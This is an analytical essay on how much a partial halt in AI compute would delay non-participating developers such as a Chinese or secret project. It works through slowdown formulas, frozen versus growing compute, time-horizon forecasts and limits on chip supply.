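Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with about 90% of its R&D compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs, although "training" may not mean the same thing in the two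 sources. Whitfill and Wu co-authored that 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

The frontier-experiment formula gives two very different answers for a halt. Suppose a non-participant has a tenth of the leader's compute and makes its largest training runs ten times smaller too. It can then run as many experiments near its own frontier as the leader can near the leader's, and its research doesn't slow at all. If it keeps its training runs at the leader's size, it can do only a tenth as many experiments, and with σ at zero its research goes ten times slower. Which answer applies depends on whether a developer can find good algorithms for large models by experimenting on small ones.

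Josephson argues that this often fails. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50. Three improvements that help at any scale together cut it by a factor of only 3.5 when his team tested them on a small version of GPT-2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly reports that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 6-fold in training runs of 10^15 operations to 28-fold at 10^17.

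But a sixfold saving is easy to notice. The commenter who replied to Josephson pointed out that researchers first demonstrated the transformer, and two other advances he discusses, with runs equivalent to about an hour on one H100. Even a non-participant with a hundredth of the leader's compute could run many experiments of that size. These advances were unusually large, however, and smaller ones may be harder to detect without bigger runs.

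### Whether survey answers hold for a tenfold cut

People who estimate α usually have in mind a modest change to how a company works now. Formulas that give similar results for modest changes can differ on large ones. The table shows the slowdown that the CES formula gives when compute falls and labour stays the same. In every row, γ is 0.5 and α starts at 0.5.

| σ | Slowdown with 2 times less compute | 10 times less | 100 times less |
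|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 17 |
| 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 1.4 | 4.1 | 26 |

Evidence about halving compute could not distinguish these rows. They differ by a factor of two at a tenth of the compute, and by a factor of nine at a hundredth.

The AI Futures Project's survey figure of 2.5 is for a tenfold increase in compute, not a tenfold cut. Under Cobb-Douglas, a tenfold cut slows research by the same factor that a tenfold increase speeds it up. When the inputs are complements, the cut has the larger effect. With ρ at −0.4, ten times more compute makes research 2.4 times faster, almost the same as the survey figure, while ten times less makes it 4.1 times slower. A researcher could therefore answer the survey question correctly and still give a number that understates the effect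 of a cut.

One reply is that the history of the field suggests compute and labour are not strong complements. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the human labour devoted to frontier research by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would already be the bottleneck and extra chips would be nearly worthless, but companies still compete for both chips and researchers. This suggests that ρ is close to 0 and that a constant α is a fair approximation over a wide range. The argument is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters, because their number has changed far less than raw compute has.

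Researchers can also adapt to having less compute. Forethought notes that economists find firms can more easily substitute one input for another over longer periods, when they have time to reorganise production. The AI Futures Project expects projects with vast amounts of AI labour to shift to research that needs less compute, though its model leaves out this shift. Both effects would reduce the slowdown more in a halt lasting years than in one lasting months.

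A non-participant may already have adapted to having less compute. The survey question concerns a leading company whose compute suddenly changes, whereas a developer such as DeepSeek has worked with fewer chips for years. Josephson cites DeepSeek's V3 model, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. However, this comparison doesn't measure research speed.

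## Delay when the non-participant's compute stays fixed

A non-participant with fewer chips makes discoveries more slowly and has less training compute to turn each discovery into a better model. A delay estimate has to combine both effects. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions from July 2026, gives a best guess that the intelligence explosion would go about six times slower with ten times less research compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. "Intelligence explosion" here means the period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The group considers this slowdown estimate central to judging any policy that works by limiting compute.

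The model behind the number describes compute cuts in general. It compares two projects that reach the same capability at the same time and then stop adding compute. One keeps all its chips and the other keeps a tenth of them. In a partial halt, the first project represents the would-be leader and the second represents the non-participant. The slowdown factor N is then 6 if the non-participant starts level with the leader and has equally good algorithms.

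### Why past training compute causes trouble

The usual way to calculate effective compute is to multiply today's software efficiency by all the training compute used so far. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models that work this way, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. The method is adequate while compute grows smoothly, but it doesn't represent a sudden cut well. A cut reduces the rate at which a developer uses training compute, but the formula contains only the accumulated total, so the modeller has to decide how the cut affects that total.

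Dividing the total by ten overstates the slowdown, because it implies that effective compute, and therefore capability, would immediately drop tenfold, as if the developer had to retrain its best model from scratch on the smaller budget. The developer still has that model, and can keep training it and use it to speed up the rest of its research.

Leaving the total unadjusted understates the slowdown. The total barely changes over a few years, so in the formula capability keeps growing at nearly the speed of software progress. Software accounts for most of the growth, so under the formula even a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by only about half, or less. The formula wrongly applies each new algorithm to all past training, including runs that finished years before it was invented.

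Suppose a developer has done 100 units of training at a software efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 100. Its researchers then double the efficiency. If effective compute is total training multiplied by current efficiency, it jumps to 200 at once. If better algorithms improve only future training, it stays at 100 until the developer trains some more. In that second case, a developer that does 100 units of training a year will reach 300 after a year, while one with a tenth of the chips will reach 120.

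The AI Futures Project's model of a compute cut takes the second approach. Let E be effective compute, F the rate of training and S the software efficiency. Then

E′ = F × S

where E′ is the amount by which E grows per year. A cut reduces F and leaves E where it was.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

Capability grows at the relative rate g = E′/E = F × S / E. If F is constant, the growth of g depends on the difference between two rates:

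g′/g = s − g

Here s is the growth rate of software efficiency. g rises when capability grows more slowly than software efficiency and falls when capability grows faster, so g approaches s. In the long run, a project with a fixed number of chips becomes more capable as fast as its algorithms improve.

A tenfold cut in F therefore has a larger effect at first than in the long run. It immediately reduces g tenfold. Software progress, s, falls by less because research speed depends on compute through an exponent α below 1, so g then recovers towards the new, lower s.

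To find the lasting effect, one needs to know how software progress depends on research. The model uses a standard formula from growth economics:

s = R / S^β

R is research effort, and the difficulty parameter β describes how much harder each improvement becomes as S rises. When the two projects have the same capability, which the slower one reaches later, their AI researchers are equally skilled, so their research effort differs only because of compute. The smaller project has 1/k as much compute, so its research effort is 1/k^α as large.

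There is one more difference between them. The smaller project has trained on fewer chips, so it must have better algorithms to have reached the same capability. Let q be its software efficiency divided by the leader's. Because it has already found more of the easy improvements, its next ones are harder by a factor of q^β. In total, its software progress is slower by

N = k^α × q^β

The value of q follows from the long-run condition that g equals s, which means that F × S / E = s, or S = s × E / F. At the same E, the smaller project has an s that is N times lower and an F that is k times lower, so q = k/N. Substituting this gives

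N^(1+β) = k^α × k^β

N = k^((α+β)/(1+β))

Capability does not appear in the result, so the ratio of the two projects' speeds is the same at every capability level. If the smaller project takes N times as long for each small step, it takes N times as long for the whole interval, even if both projects speed up as they go.

When β is close to zero, improvements do not get harder, so the smaller project's need for better algorithms adds nothing to the slowdown, and N is k^α. When β is very large, algorithms hardly improve however much effort goes into them, so capability depends on training compute alone and N approaches k. The table shows the slowdown between these limits for a tenfold cut.

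| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| α = 0.65 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| α = 0.75 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

The survey-based figure for α in research today is 0.4. In the AI Futures Project's model, α rises towards 0.65 as AI takes over the research. With that α, a β of about 0.58 gives an N of 6. The smaller project would then have algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as the leader's at the same capability.

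Capability slows more than research everywhere in the table except where β is zero. With an α of 0.4, a tenfold cut slows research effort by a factor of only 2.5, but if β is 1 it slows capability by a factor of 5. Treating a survey answer about research speed as the slowdown in AI progress will therefore underestimate the delay, perhaps by half.

### Short intervals and long ones

The formula gives the long-run slowdown. Just after the cut, the smaller project improves k times more slowly, rather than N times, because it has not yet developed the better algorithms that partly make up for having fewer chips. How much this matters depends on the length of the interval.

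The next table illustrates how both projects progress from the moment of the cut, using the equations above with k = 10, α = 0.65 and β = 0.58. The leader's software efficiency grows tenfold a year, roughly the AI Futures Project's guess for the current rate, and its researchers improve just fast enough to keep that rate constant.

| Gain in effective compute | Leader's time | Smaller project's time | Ratio |
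|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 6 months | 3.7 years | 7.4 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 6.8 years | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 2 years | 12.8 years | 6.4 |

The slow start delays the smaller project by about nine extra months, for any interval long enough for growth to settle. With an N of 6 and a one-year interval, the long-run formula D = (N − 1) × T gives a delay of five years, while the full calculation gives 5.8 years. The formula is good enough for most purposes, given how uncertain N is.

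### The simulated range

The AI Futures Project also tested the formula with simulations. It changed its main forecasting model to treat training compute as a flow, then simulated tenfold cuts under many parameter combinations. The median slowdown was about 6. With the parameters fixed at their medians, N ranged from 5.2 to about 6 depending on the capability level when the cut took place, so the algebraic result that N barely depends on capability held up fairly well.

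The timing matters somewhat more if the cut comes early. When the group simulated a cut two years before an Automated Coder (an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff), the median N fell to about 5. Humans do more of the research before an Automated Coder arrives, so α is lower. With β at 0.58, an N of 5 corresponds to an α of 0.53, about halfway between the survey figure and the value for automated research.

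Most of the range from 3.5 to 8 comes from uncertainty about how fast software efficiency is growing now, and the other main source is the survey-based α. For a non-participant with a tenth of the leader's compute, the range is wide enough to change a policy conclusion. If the leader would have needed a year, the delay is 2.5 years at the low end and seven at the high end.

Similar slowdowns can cause very different delays, depending on when the halt starts. One reader used the same framework to model a 90% cut in the leading laboratory's present and future compute, combined with damage to the chip supply. An early cut delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but a cut made just before the final training run would have ended delayed it by only six months, because almost no work was left to slow down.

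### Applying the comparison to a real halt

The model also holds the leader's compute fixed. Without a halt, a real leader would keep buying chips and reach the milestone sooner than the model's leader. The delay caused by the halt is therefore more than (N − 1) times the time the real leader would have needed. The delay would be shorter if the non-participant's compute grew. So a sixfold slowdown in the model does not mean that AI will arrive six times later than expected.

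The model also treats all training as one continuous run that has been under way forever, in which old training never loses its value. Developers sometimes start again with a new design and have to build up effective compute from nothing, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips. The model leaves out these restarts, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the estimate.

Another assumption is that a developer with fewer chips cuts experiments, automated researchers and training by the same proportion. This matters less than one might expect. If the ratio for experiments is k_x and the ratio for training is k_f, the derivation gives

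N^(1+β) = k_x^α × k_f^β

The split of chips between uses that makes progress fastest depends on α and β but not on the total number of chips. A small project would choose the same split as a large one, so it cannot avoid the slowdown by reallocating its chips.

The two ratios would differ if the non-participant's chips were better at some kinds of work than others, as China's H800s are. Suppose a project has a tenth of the leader's compute on paper but gets only half the expected work from it in training. Then k_x is 10 and k_f is 20. With the parameters used above, N is 7.7, rather than the 6 that counting chips would give.

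### A non-participant with less than 2% of world compute

A tenfold gap would be small if nearly every country joined a halt and the only non-participant were a secret project. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes an estimate for this case. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to restrict AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The halt is not permanent, since the agreement lets capabilities rise slowly under supervision after an initial shutdown. But a secret project would matter for the same reason as any other non-participant, because it could reach dangerous capabilities before the supervised projects did.

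The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute outside the agreement. In the scenario branch that follows such a project, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development. According to a reader who went through the dates, the project would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the untracked share as 1.5% and reports the AI Futures Project's conclusion that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to become a decisive threat.

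The formula offers a rough check on this conclusion. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, the exponent is log 6 / log 10, or 0.78, and for other compute ratios

N = k^0.78

Calculating k also requires the research compute of the project that would have led. The scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents imply about 100 million for research across all developers. We assume that the largest project has 15% of that, or 15 million, which is roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. We also assume that the secret project uses none of its compute to serve customers.

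| Secret project's share of world compute | H100-equivalents | k | N | Time for two years of the leader's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 75 | 29 | 58 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 30 | 14 | 28 years |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 10 | 6 | 12 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 5.4 | 3.7 | 7 years |

With 500,000 H100-equivalents, the project would take 14 years to do what the leader could do in one. If it started in 2030, it would finish in 2044, which matches the scenario. The match is partly luck, because the size of the leading project is a guess. The project would take about 10 years if the leader had 10 million H100-equivalents, and about 18 if the leader had 20 million. Still, a project of this size would need a decade or longer to do a year of the leader's work if the leader had more than about 10% of the world's research compute.

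The conclusion is much less secure for larger shares. The group's median estimate for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that other countries discover it, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the amount in the scenario. A project of that size would take only six years to do one year of the leader's work. With 1.5% of world compute, the share that Astral Codex Ten mentions, a project would take three and a half. The claim of more than a decade holds at these sizes only if the leader would have needed about two or three years.

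In the group's scenario, the agreement begins about a year before an Automated Coder would have arrived, and the step from there to superintelligence takes additional time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports one author's estimate of a 30% chance that this step takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. These intervals assume that compute keeps growing, so they would be longer for a leader with a fixed number of chips. If the total would be two years with growing compute, which is plausible, the median project would need 12 years with fixed compute. But if the last step were very short, it might need about six, and the agreement would have far less time than its designers planned for.

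### Extrapolating beyond a tenfold gap

The exponent of 0.78 comes from simulations of a tenfold cut, and a k of 30 or 75 is well outside that range. If the 80% interval for a tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8, the exponent lies between 0.54 and 0.90. The interval then widens as k grows, from about 6 to 22 for a k of 30 to about 10 to 49 for a k of 75. Even these ranges assume that the same exponent applies to cuts of every size.

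At such gaps the slowdown may be larger, because α may rise as chips become scarcer and because a very small project lacks the compute for the large training runs that some algorithms need. Years of adapting to scarcity would reduce the slowdown, as would copying published algorithms, which the formula leaves out.

One of the scenario's authors gave a figure for an even smaller project, which allows another check. While discussing what would happen if governments dismantled the chip industry, he imagined a secret project with 100,000 chips and supposed that it might improve its algorithms by "an OOM or two" (one or two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10 to 100) between 2030 and 2040.

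OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents of research compute at the end of 2025. Compared with that, a secret project with 100,000 has a k of 8.7 and an N of 5.4, so ten years of its work would equal a little under two years at a leading laboratory of OpenAI's size. If algorithms at such a laboratory improve tenfold a year, the secret project would improve its own about 70-fold in those ten years, which is within the author's range. Both figures depend on the same group's view of how compute affects research, so their agreement shows only that the estimates are consistent with each other.

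### Why one year of work would take more than ten

Readers of the scenario doubted its long delay. One asked why a secret project would need over ten years for what looked like one more year of work, especially as the plan requires developers to publish their algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret project would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. It agreed that algorithm leaks matter and said they are one of the main reasons the plan lets permitted projects advance by adding chips instead of improving algorithms.

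Comparing the secret project's chips with all 200 million overstates the gap, because half of those chips serve customers and several developers share the rest. If one developer had owned all 100 million research chips, k would be 200 and a year's work would take the secret project about 62 years, far longer than the scenario allows. The smaller gap between the project and one large developer is enough to explain a 14-year delay.

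Published algorithms are a more serious problem for the estimate. In the equation E′ = F × S, S rises with a project's own research and with anything it can copy. If the algorithms available to everyone become twice as efficient each year, even a project that does no research will eventually double its effective compute every year, however few chips it has. Suppose the project starts at a thirtieth of the leader's training rate, and the leader's earlier growth was tenfold a year. The project would then increase its effective compute 100-fold in about ten years, compared with 28 years under the long-run formula if it relied only on its own research. The delay in the scenario therefore depends on whether the agreement slows public algorithmic progress to well below its present pace.

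The same reader asked why the secret project would have to start from 2030 capabilities. The agreement permits more capable models as time passes, and by the mid-2030s they match the best human experts. If a secret project could obtain such a model, or train its own on the model's outputs, it would have only the last part of the interval left to cover. The AI Futures Project lists preventing model theft and limiting what others can gain by distillation among the questions that still need research. Its estimate for the secret project is most reliable if both problems have good solutions.

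### Whether half a million chips are already enough

In another objection, a reader compared chips with brains, assuming that a human brain performs a million billion operations per second (one petaFLOP per second). By that estimate, the group's median secret project, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could match the processing of 1.5 to 6 million brains. The reader imagined a simulated brain running at a hundred times normal speed. It could gain 25 years of experience in three months, and the project could then train copies of it in thousands of different directions.

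The AI Futures Project thought this argument supported its plan. Algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not, so the plan increases permitted compute while holding algorithms back. The AI Futures Project also pointed out that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection.

The reply is about how a secret project might acquire a brain-like algorithm from others. Nothing in it rules out running such an algorithm on the project's chips. If brains need about as much processing as the reader assumed, the number of chips doesn't strictly limit what a small project could eventually do. But N measures how slowly the project would find better algorithms, and knowing that a very good one exists doesn't help much in estimating how long the search would take.

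Past forecasts show that processing rates only loosely predict dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing rate to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* still calls the record of this method surprisingly good, because others who used it around 2000 predicted dates in the late 2020s. Such forecasts came within a decade or two of current expectations, but a delay estimate needs more precision.

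In the most worrying version of the objection, someone else makes the discovery. One reader argued that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then give little protection. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress, though it does not ban researchers from sharing ideas. Another reader expected no such breakthrough, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

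The model doesn't account for a sudden discovery of this kind, because it assumes that improvements arrive steadily and get harder to find at a constant rate. If a single publication raised S by a factor of 1,000, the secret project could benefit as soon as it had trained a model using the discovery, and we could infer almost nothing about the remaining delay from the previous slowdown. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is. The delays of 14 and 28 years are therefore estimates for the case where progress stays gradual.

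Chip failures would have the opposite effect. A reader remarked that AI chips probably last only about five years in heavy use. A secret project that could not replace them would lose compute during a delay of ten years or more, whereas the model assumes a constant supply. Each halving of its chips would make its progress about 1.7 times slower. If a project had 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2030 and half as many in 2035, its N would be about 24 instead of 14 for the second five years.

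## Delay when compute keeps growing or its growth stops

The frozen-compute model gives long delays because its non-participant never adds a chip. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. If non-participants share in that growth, a halt delays AI much less.

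### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues link compute growth to AI progress and forecast what would happen if compute growth slowed. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially over roughly the same period.

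It has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of software efficiency S and training compute C:

Y = f(S × C)

The function f can take any smooth form. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

s = c × X^α / S^β

Here s is the growth rate of software efficiency, X is experiment compute and c is a constant. The frozen-compute model uses the same formula, but with experiment compute as the only input to research, because it assumes that labour is not a constraint.

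Let g be the growth rate of compute. (In the frozen-compute derivation, g was the growth rate of capability.) Growing compute pushes s up at the rate αg, while the increasing difficulty of new improvements pulls it down at the rate βs:

s′/s = αg − βs

So s settles where the two effects cancel:

s = (α/β) × g

In this steady state, algorithms improve in proportion to compute growth, and effective compute grows at the rate (1 + α/β) × g. The last step is from effective compute to the time horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Then

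growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + α/β) × g

Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute then halves, the time horizon will double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for α/β. With these values, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. That fits the OpenAI data, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

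The result holds only once s has settled, which Whitfill and colleagues expect to take months. Under the equation for s, the adjustment has a half-life of ln 2/(αg). When compute triples every year, the half-life is about eight months if α is 1, but 19 months if α is 0.4, the survey-based figure. With the lower α, the steady state poorly approximates the first few years after a change in compute growth.

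### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, then among models that share the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same in every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also used METR's own tasks, though with less care than METR usually takes.

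They gave each combination of model and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 91% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained its 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter models on the same body of text, so data per parameter fell as the models grew. That ratio probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

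The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it uses only two model families, and a slight bend remains. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's projected compute

In OpenAI's projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Under these assumptions, agents can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The second delay is longer because agents reach 80% reliability on a given task later than 50%, so more of the progress must happen after growth slows.

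If γ falls as compute grows, as the bend in the test data might suggest, the delays get longer. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

More recent evidence suggests shorter delays. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four months, and a colleague estimated every 4.5 months. If agents improve that fast, they could complete month-long tasks before compute growth slows much.

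Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, though automated researchers could change it much more. If the number of human researchers keeps growing while the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon grows about 45% more slowly, compared with 50% when the model leaves researchers out. The formula is linear in compute growth, so stopping that growth would eventually slow the time horizon's growth by about 90%.

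### A fixed delay when everyone's compute grows

The forecasts describe a general slowdown in compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not apply their model to a partial halt, so what follows is an inference from their equations.

Suppose the non-participant has k times less compute than the leader, and both would grow at the rate g. If the leader's compute at time t is K₀e^(gt), the non-participant's is

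K₀e^(gt) / k = K₀e^(g × (t − ln(k)/g))

The non-participant therefore has the compute that the leader had ln(k)/g years earlier. Compute is the only input in this model, so in the steady state the non-participant also has the algorithms and the capability that the leader had then. If the leader halts, every later milestone arrives late by

D = ln(k) / g

Neither α nor β appears in the formula. The non-participant follows the leader's path with the same inputs, only later, so how much each input contributes doesn't affect the delay.

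| Growth of compute per year | Delay if k = 1.4 | If k = 5 | If k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 0.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 0.3 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 0.2 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |

The row for fivefold growth matches the recent trend in training compute, but part of that growth came from longer training runs. Over a halt of several years, a non-participant's compute is unlikely to grow much faster than its supply of chips, so the middle rows are more realistic.

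For a pooled Chinese project with a k of 1.4, the delay is only four or five months. The formula ln(k)/g leaves out copying, so a real follower that copies the leader can trail by less than this.

This delay is the same whether the milestone is one year away or ten. But in the frozen-compute model, every step takes N times as long, so the delay grows with the distance to the milestone. The next table shows how much this matters. It uses the research equation above and the training equation from the frozen-compute model, E′ = F × S, with α and β set to 0.5. Without the halt, the leader's compute would have tripled every year. The non-participant starts with the same capability and algorithms as the leader but a tenth of the compute.

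| Time the leader would have needed | Delay if the non-participant's compute also triples every year | Delay if its compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 8.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 25 years |

With growing compute, the delay rises towards a limit of 2.1 years. It starts lower because the non-participant begins level with the leader and takes time to fall behind. With frozen compute, the delay grows without limit. The delays in the last column are longer than those in the frozen-compute model, partly because the leader in this comparison would have kept adding chips. They also leave out AI's growing contribution to research, which would shorten the longest delays considerably. Even so, for a milestone two years away, the non-participant's access to new chips changes the delay far more than any plausible error in α.

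### Why the steady-state formula fails when growth stops

A developer with a fixed number of chips can still run experiments and find better algorithms, so AI progress can continue when g is zero. In that case, the proportional rule implies that progress stops, and ln(k)/g becomes infinite. Both results are wrong for any halt of realistic length.

The rule fails because it describes the steady state, which takes longer to reach as g gets smaller. At zero growth the half-life ln 2/(αg) is infinite. The research equation itself still works, and with constant compute it gives

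s = s₀ / (1 + β × s₀ × t)

where s₀ is the growth rate of software efficiency when compute stops growing. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year and β is 0.5. In the first year after the stop, it still grows 2.4-fold. After five years it is growing by about a third a year, and after ten years by 18%. Progress fades over many years, and a milestone that was close when growth stopped may arrive only a little late.

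### Stopping growth in 2027 or in 2029

In 2026, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model posted two runs in which compute for experiments and training stops growing but does not shrink. The runs measure how much later an Automated Coder arrives and how long it then takes to reach superintelligence.

| When compute growth stops | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
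|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

In the run where compute growth stops in 2027, the Automated Coder arrives about nine years late and superintelligence at least 13 years late. In the run where growth stops in 2029, the delays are only one year and almost four years.

These runs come closest to describing a non-participant that matches the leader in capability and chips but cannot get more chips, such as a pooled national project that can no longer import them. They were not designed to model a partial halt.

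Timing matters so much because a developer that stops growing loses only the compute it would have added later, and that loss builds up over time. In the model, experiment compute triples every year at first, and growth slows to doubling every year by 2030. A developer that stops adding chips at the start of 2027 therefore has roughly 15 times less compute in early 2030 than it would have had. With an α of 0.4, its research is about three times slower, and its training runs are also smaller. A developer that stops at the start of 2029 has only about 2.3 times less compute by the same date, which slows its research by a factor of 1.4. It is also much closer to the milestone when the stop takes effect.

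The developer who posted the runs also checked the 2027 result by hand. In the model, extra experiment compute raises research effort by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and extra human labour by about 1.15, so compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. When experiment compute stops growing, software progress slowly falls to 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first 12 years. Training compute, which supplied roughly half of all progress, also stops growing. Overall progress therefore averages about a quarter of its normal rate, which matches the run, where the Automated Coder takes 12 years from the start of 2027 instead of three.

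By this reasoning, progress eventually slows to 30% of one half, or 15%, of its original pace. In the time-horizon model with human labour, it slows to about 10%. These long-run estimates are close, but the time-horizon model also includes the slow decline to that pace, and most of the milestones people care about would arrive during that decline.

The runs' default date of 2030 for an Automated Coder is out of date. Kokotajlo, whose parameters the runs used, moved his median to mid-2028 in April 2026. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 would then come about 18 months before the milestone instead of three years, which is close to the situation in the 2029 run. The delay to an Automated Coder would therefore probably be nearer one or two years than nine.

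The model has also changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the August 2026 version no longer applies new algorithms to past training. They made this change partly to study policies that reduce compute. The two runs predate it, so their delays are probably too short.

### When the non-participant's compute grows at a different rate

A non-participant's compute might grow more slowly than the leader's would have, or faster. Let g_N be its growth rate during the halt, g_L the rate the leader would have had, and T the time the leader would have needed. The non-participant reaches the amount of compute the leader would have had at the milestone after a delay of

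D = ln(k)/g_N + (g_L/g_N − 1) × T

The first term is the fixed delay, and the second grows with the distance to the milestone. If k is 10 and the leader's compute would have tripled every year, a non-participant whose compute only doubles every year reaches a milestone one year away about 3.9 years late, and a milestone three years away about 5.1 years late. These figures are somewhat too high, because a developer that adds chips slowly has more time to improve its algorithms.

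If the non-participant's compute grows faster than the leader's would have, the second term is negative. With fivefold growth and the same k, a milestone three years away would arrive only about six months late, or slightly later because the non-participant has had less time for research. A non-participant could sustain that growth for a few years if it started small and had unrestricted access to the chip market.

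### What limits a non-participant's supply of chips

For the first year or two, compute growth depends mostly on projects already under way when the halt begins. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and significantly upgrading a chip factory about two years. A new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years. A government that responded to a halt by ordering new factories would therefore get few extra chips until several years into the halt. These lead times are for companies with normal access to equipment. Political pressure can shorten some of them, and some data centres have been built faster, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days.

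Epoch AI also estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to its lead times. A non-participant with a tenth of the leader's compute might therefore expand faster than the leader could have, if it can buy the chips.

Export controls have restricted China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' smaller compute to the controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and a shortage of capital. Restrictions on finished chips limit how much compute China can add within months, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit its domestic output years later. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan describes a Chinese effort to bring nearly every segment of the chip supply chain inside the country. The more that effort succeeds, the less an export ban can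 hold down g_N in a long halt. IFP, an American think tank, recommends tightening both kinds of control to extend the American lead.

A halt might also free up chips that participants would have bought. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, chipmakers would add about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to the 20 million they had already sold. About 6% of the added chips would double the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. Diverting even a small share of participants' orders to China could therefore matter more than several years of Chinese factory expansion.

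Participants might not cancel many orders at first. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites one frontier laboratory's report that it obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before the chips go into use. Participants would still receive those chips and could use them to serve customers. If customers did not want that much compute, companies would try to cut later orders, and chipmakers would look for other buyers. Chipmakers would also have less reason to build factories after losing their largest customers, which would slow compute growth for everyone, including non-participants. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether export rules let non-participants bid for the spare chips.

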